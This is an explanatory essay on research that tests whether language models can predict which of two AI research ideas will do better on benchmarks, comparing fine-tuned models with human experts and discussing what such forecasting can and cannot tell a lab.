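Nobody has a tested method for naming the next breakthrough, but researchers have studied an easier task, choosing the better of two ideas already written down. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing methods from conference papers. Each pair came from a single paper, along with the benchmarks used to compare them. The winner was the method that did better on more benchmarks. The forecaster saw the research goal and a description of each method, but no results.

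Wen and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs of ideas and let it search for related papers published before June 2024. They tested it on 1,585 pairs, each with at least one idea published after that date. They asked about every pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the right idea both times. The fine-tuned system scored 77 per cent. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 52 per cent with the same search tool, and OpenAI's reasoning models did little better.

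They also recruited 25 researchers who specialised in language models and gave them 45 pairs in their own areas. Five people judged each pair, taking about nine minutes each, and their majority verdict was correct 48.9 per cent of the time. The tuned system scored 64.4 per cent on the same pairs. The best person on each topic, chosen after the results were known, scored 60 per cent.

The system gave 29 correct answers and the experts gave 22, a gap too small to be sure that the system is better. The experts' majority votes did no better than chance, even though about two thirds of them had published on the topic they judged and the rest had read widely about it. But nine minutes with a summary is much less than a researcher would spend before starting a project, so the test may understate what experts can do.

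Published pairs also leave out ideas that failed so badly that nobody wrote them up. To get round this, Wen and colleagues used 33 comparisons from unpublished projects, on which other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours per idea. The system got 21 right (63.6 per cent). Consistent guessing would do at least that well about 8 per cent of the time, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

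Wen and colleagues tested whether the system relied on shortcuts. Adding the names of famous labs to the losing ideas did not make it more likely to pick them. But it was right 81.6 per cent of the time when the winning idea had the more novel conceptual framework, and only 61.2 per cent of the time when the winning idea had the less novel one. It therefore seems to favour conceptual novelty, which would be a serious fault in a tool for spotting conceptual breakthroughs, because most bold ideas fail.

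A newer test shows that a model forecasts better when the ideas resemble those it was trained on. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards and trained a small model with 8 billion parameters. It scored 77.1 per cent on 869 test pairs from the same years and field as the training ideas, compared with 61.1 per cent for GPT-5. On the pairs that Wen and colleagues had collected, the best version of the model scored 67.5 per cent.

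No version reached 50 per cent on 705 pairs from 2024 or later and from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. GPT-5 scored 46 per cent. Both the dates and the fields changed, so it is unclear which caused the drop. Mule and colleagues found that one version had learned to justify its choices by calling an idea "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. GPT-5 is now well behind the frontier, so current models may do considerably better.

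Even imperfect judgement would help a lab decide what to test. Suppose a lab compares 64 ideas in a knockout contest and picks the better idea of each pair 77 per cent of the time. The best idea then has a 21 per cent chance (0.77⁶) of winning all six rounds, 13 times the 1.6 per cent chance of choosing it at random. The lab would still discard its best idea four times out of five. At 64.4 per cent accuracy, the best idea would win only 7 per cent of the time.

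These tests also favor ideas that do best on current benchmarks at scales already tried. A good judge in 2017 might have predicted that the transformer would translate better than a recurrent network. But the transformer mattered so much because its advantage grew with compute, which no result available at the time could have established.

Forecasters are better at identifying problems than predicting their solutions. Several groups had identified the bottleneck in recurrent networks before 2017, and Newman and Sutskever have each named what they think current models lack. A breakthrough in one of those areas would surprise few people, but forecasters can't infer from the problem what the solution will be or whether the first several attempts will fail.
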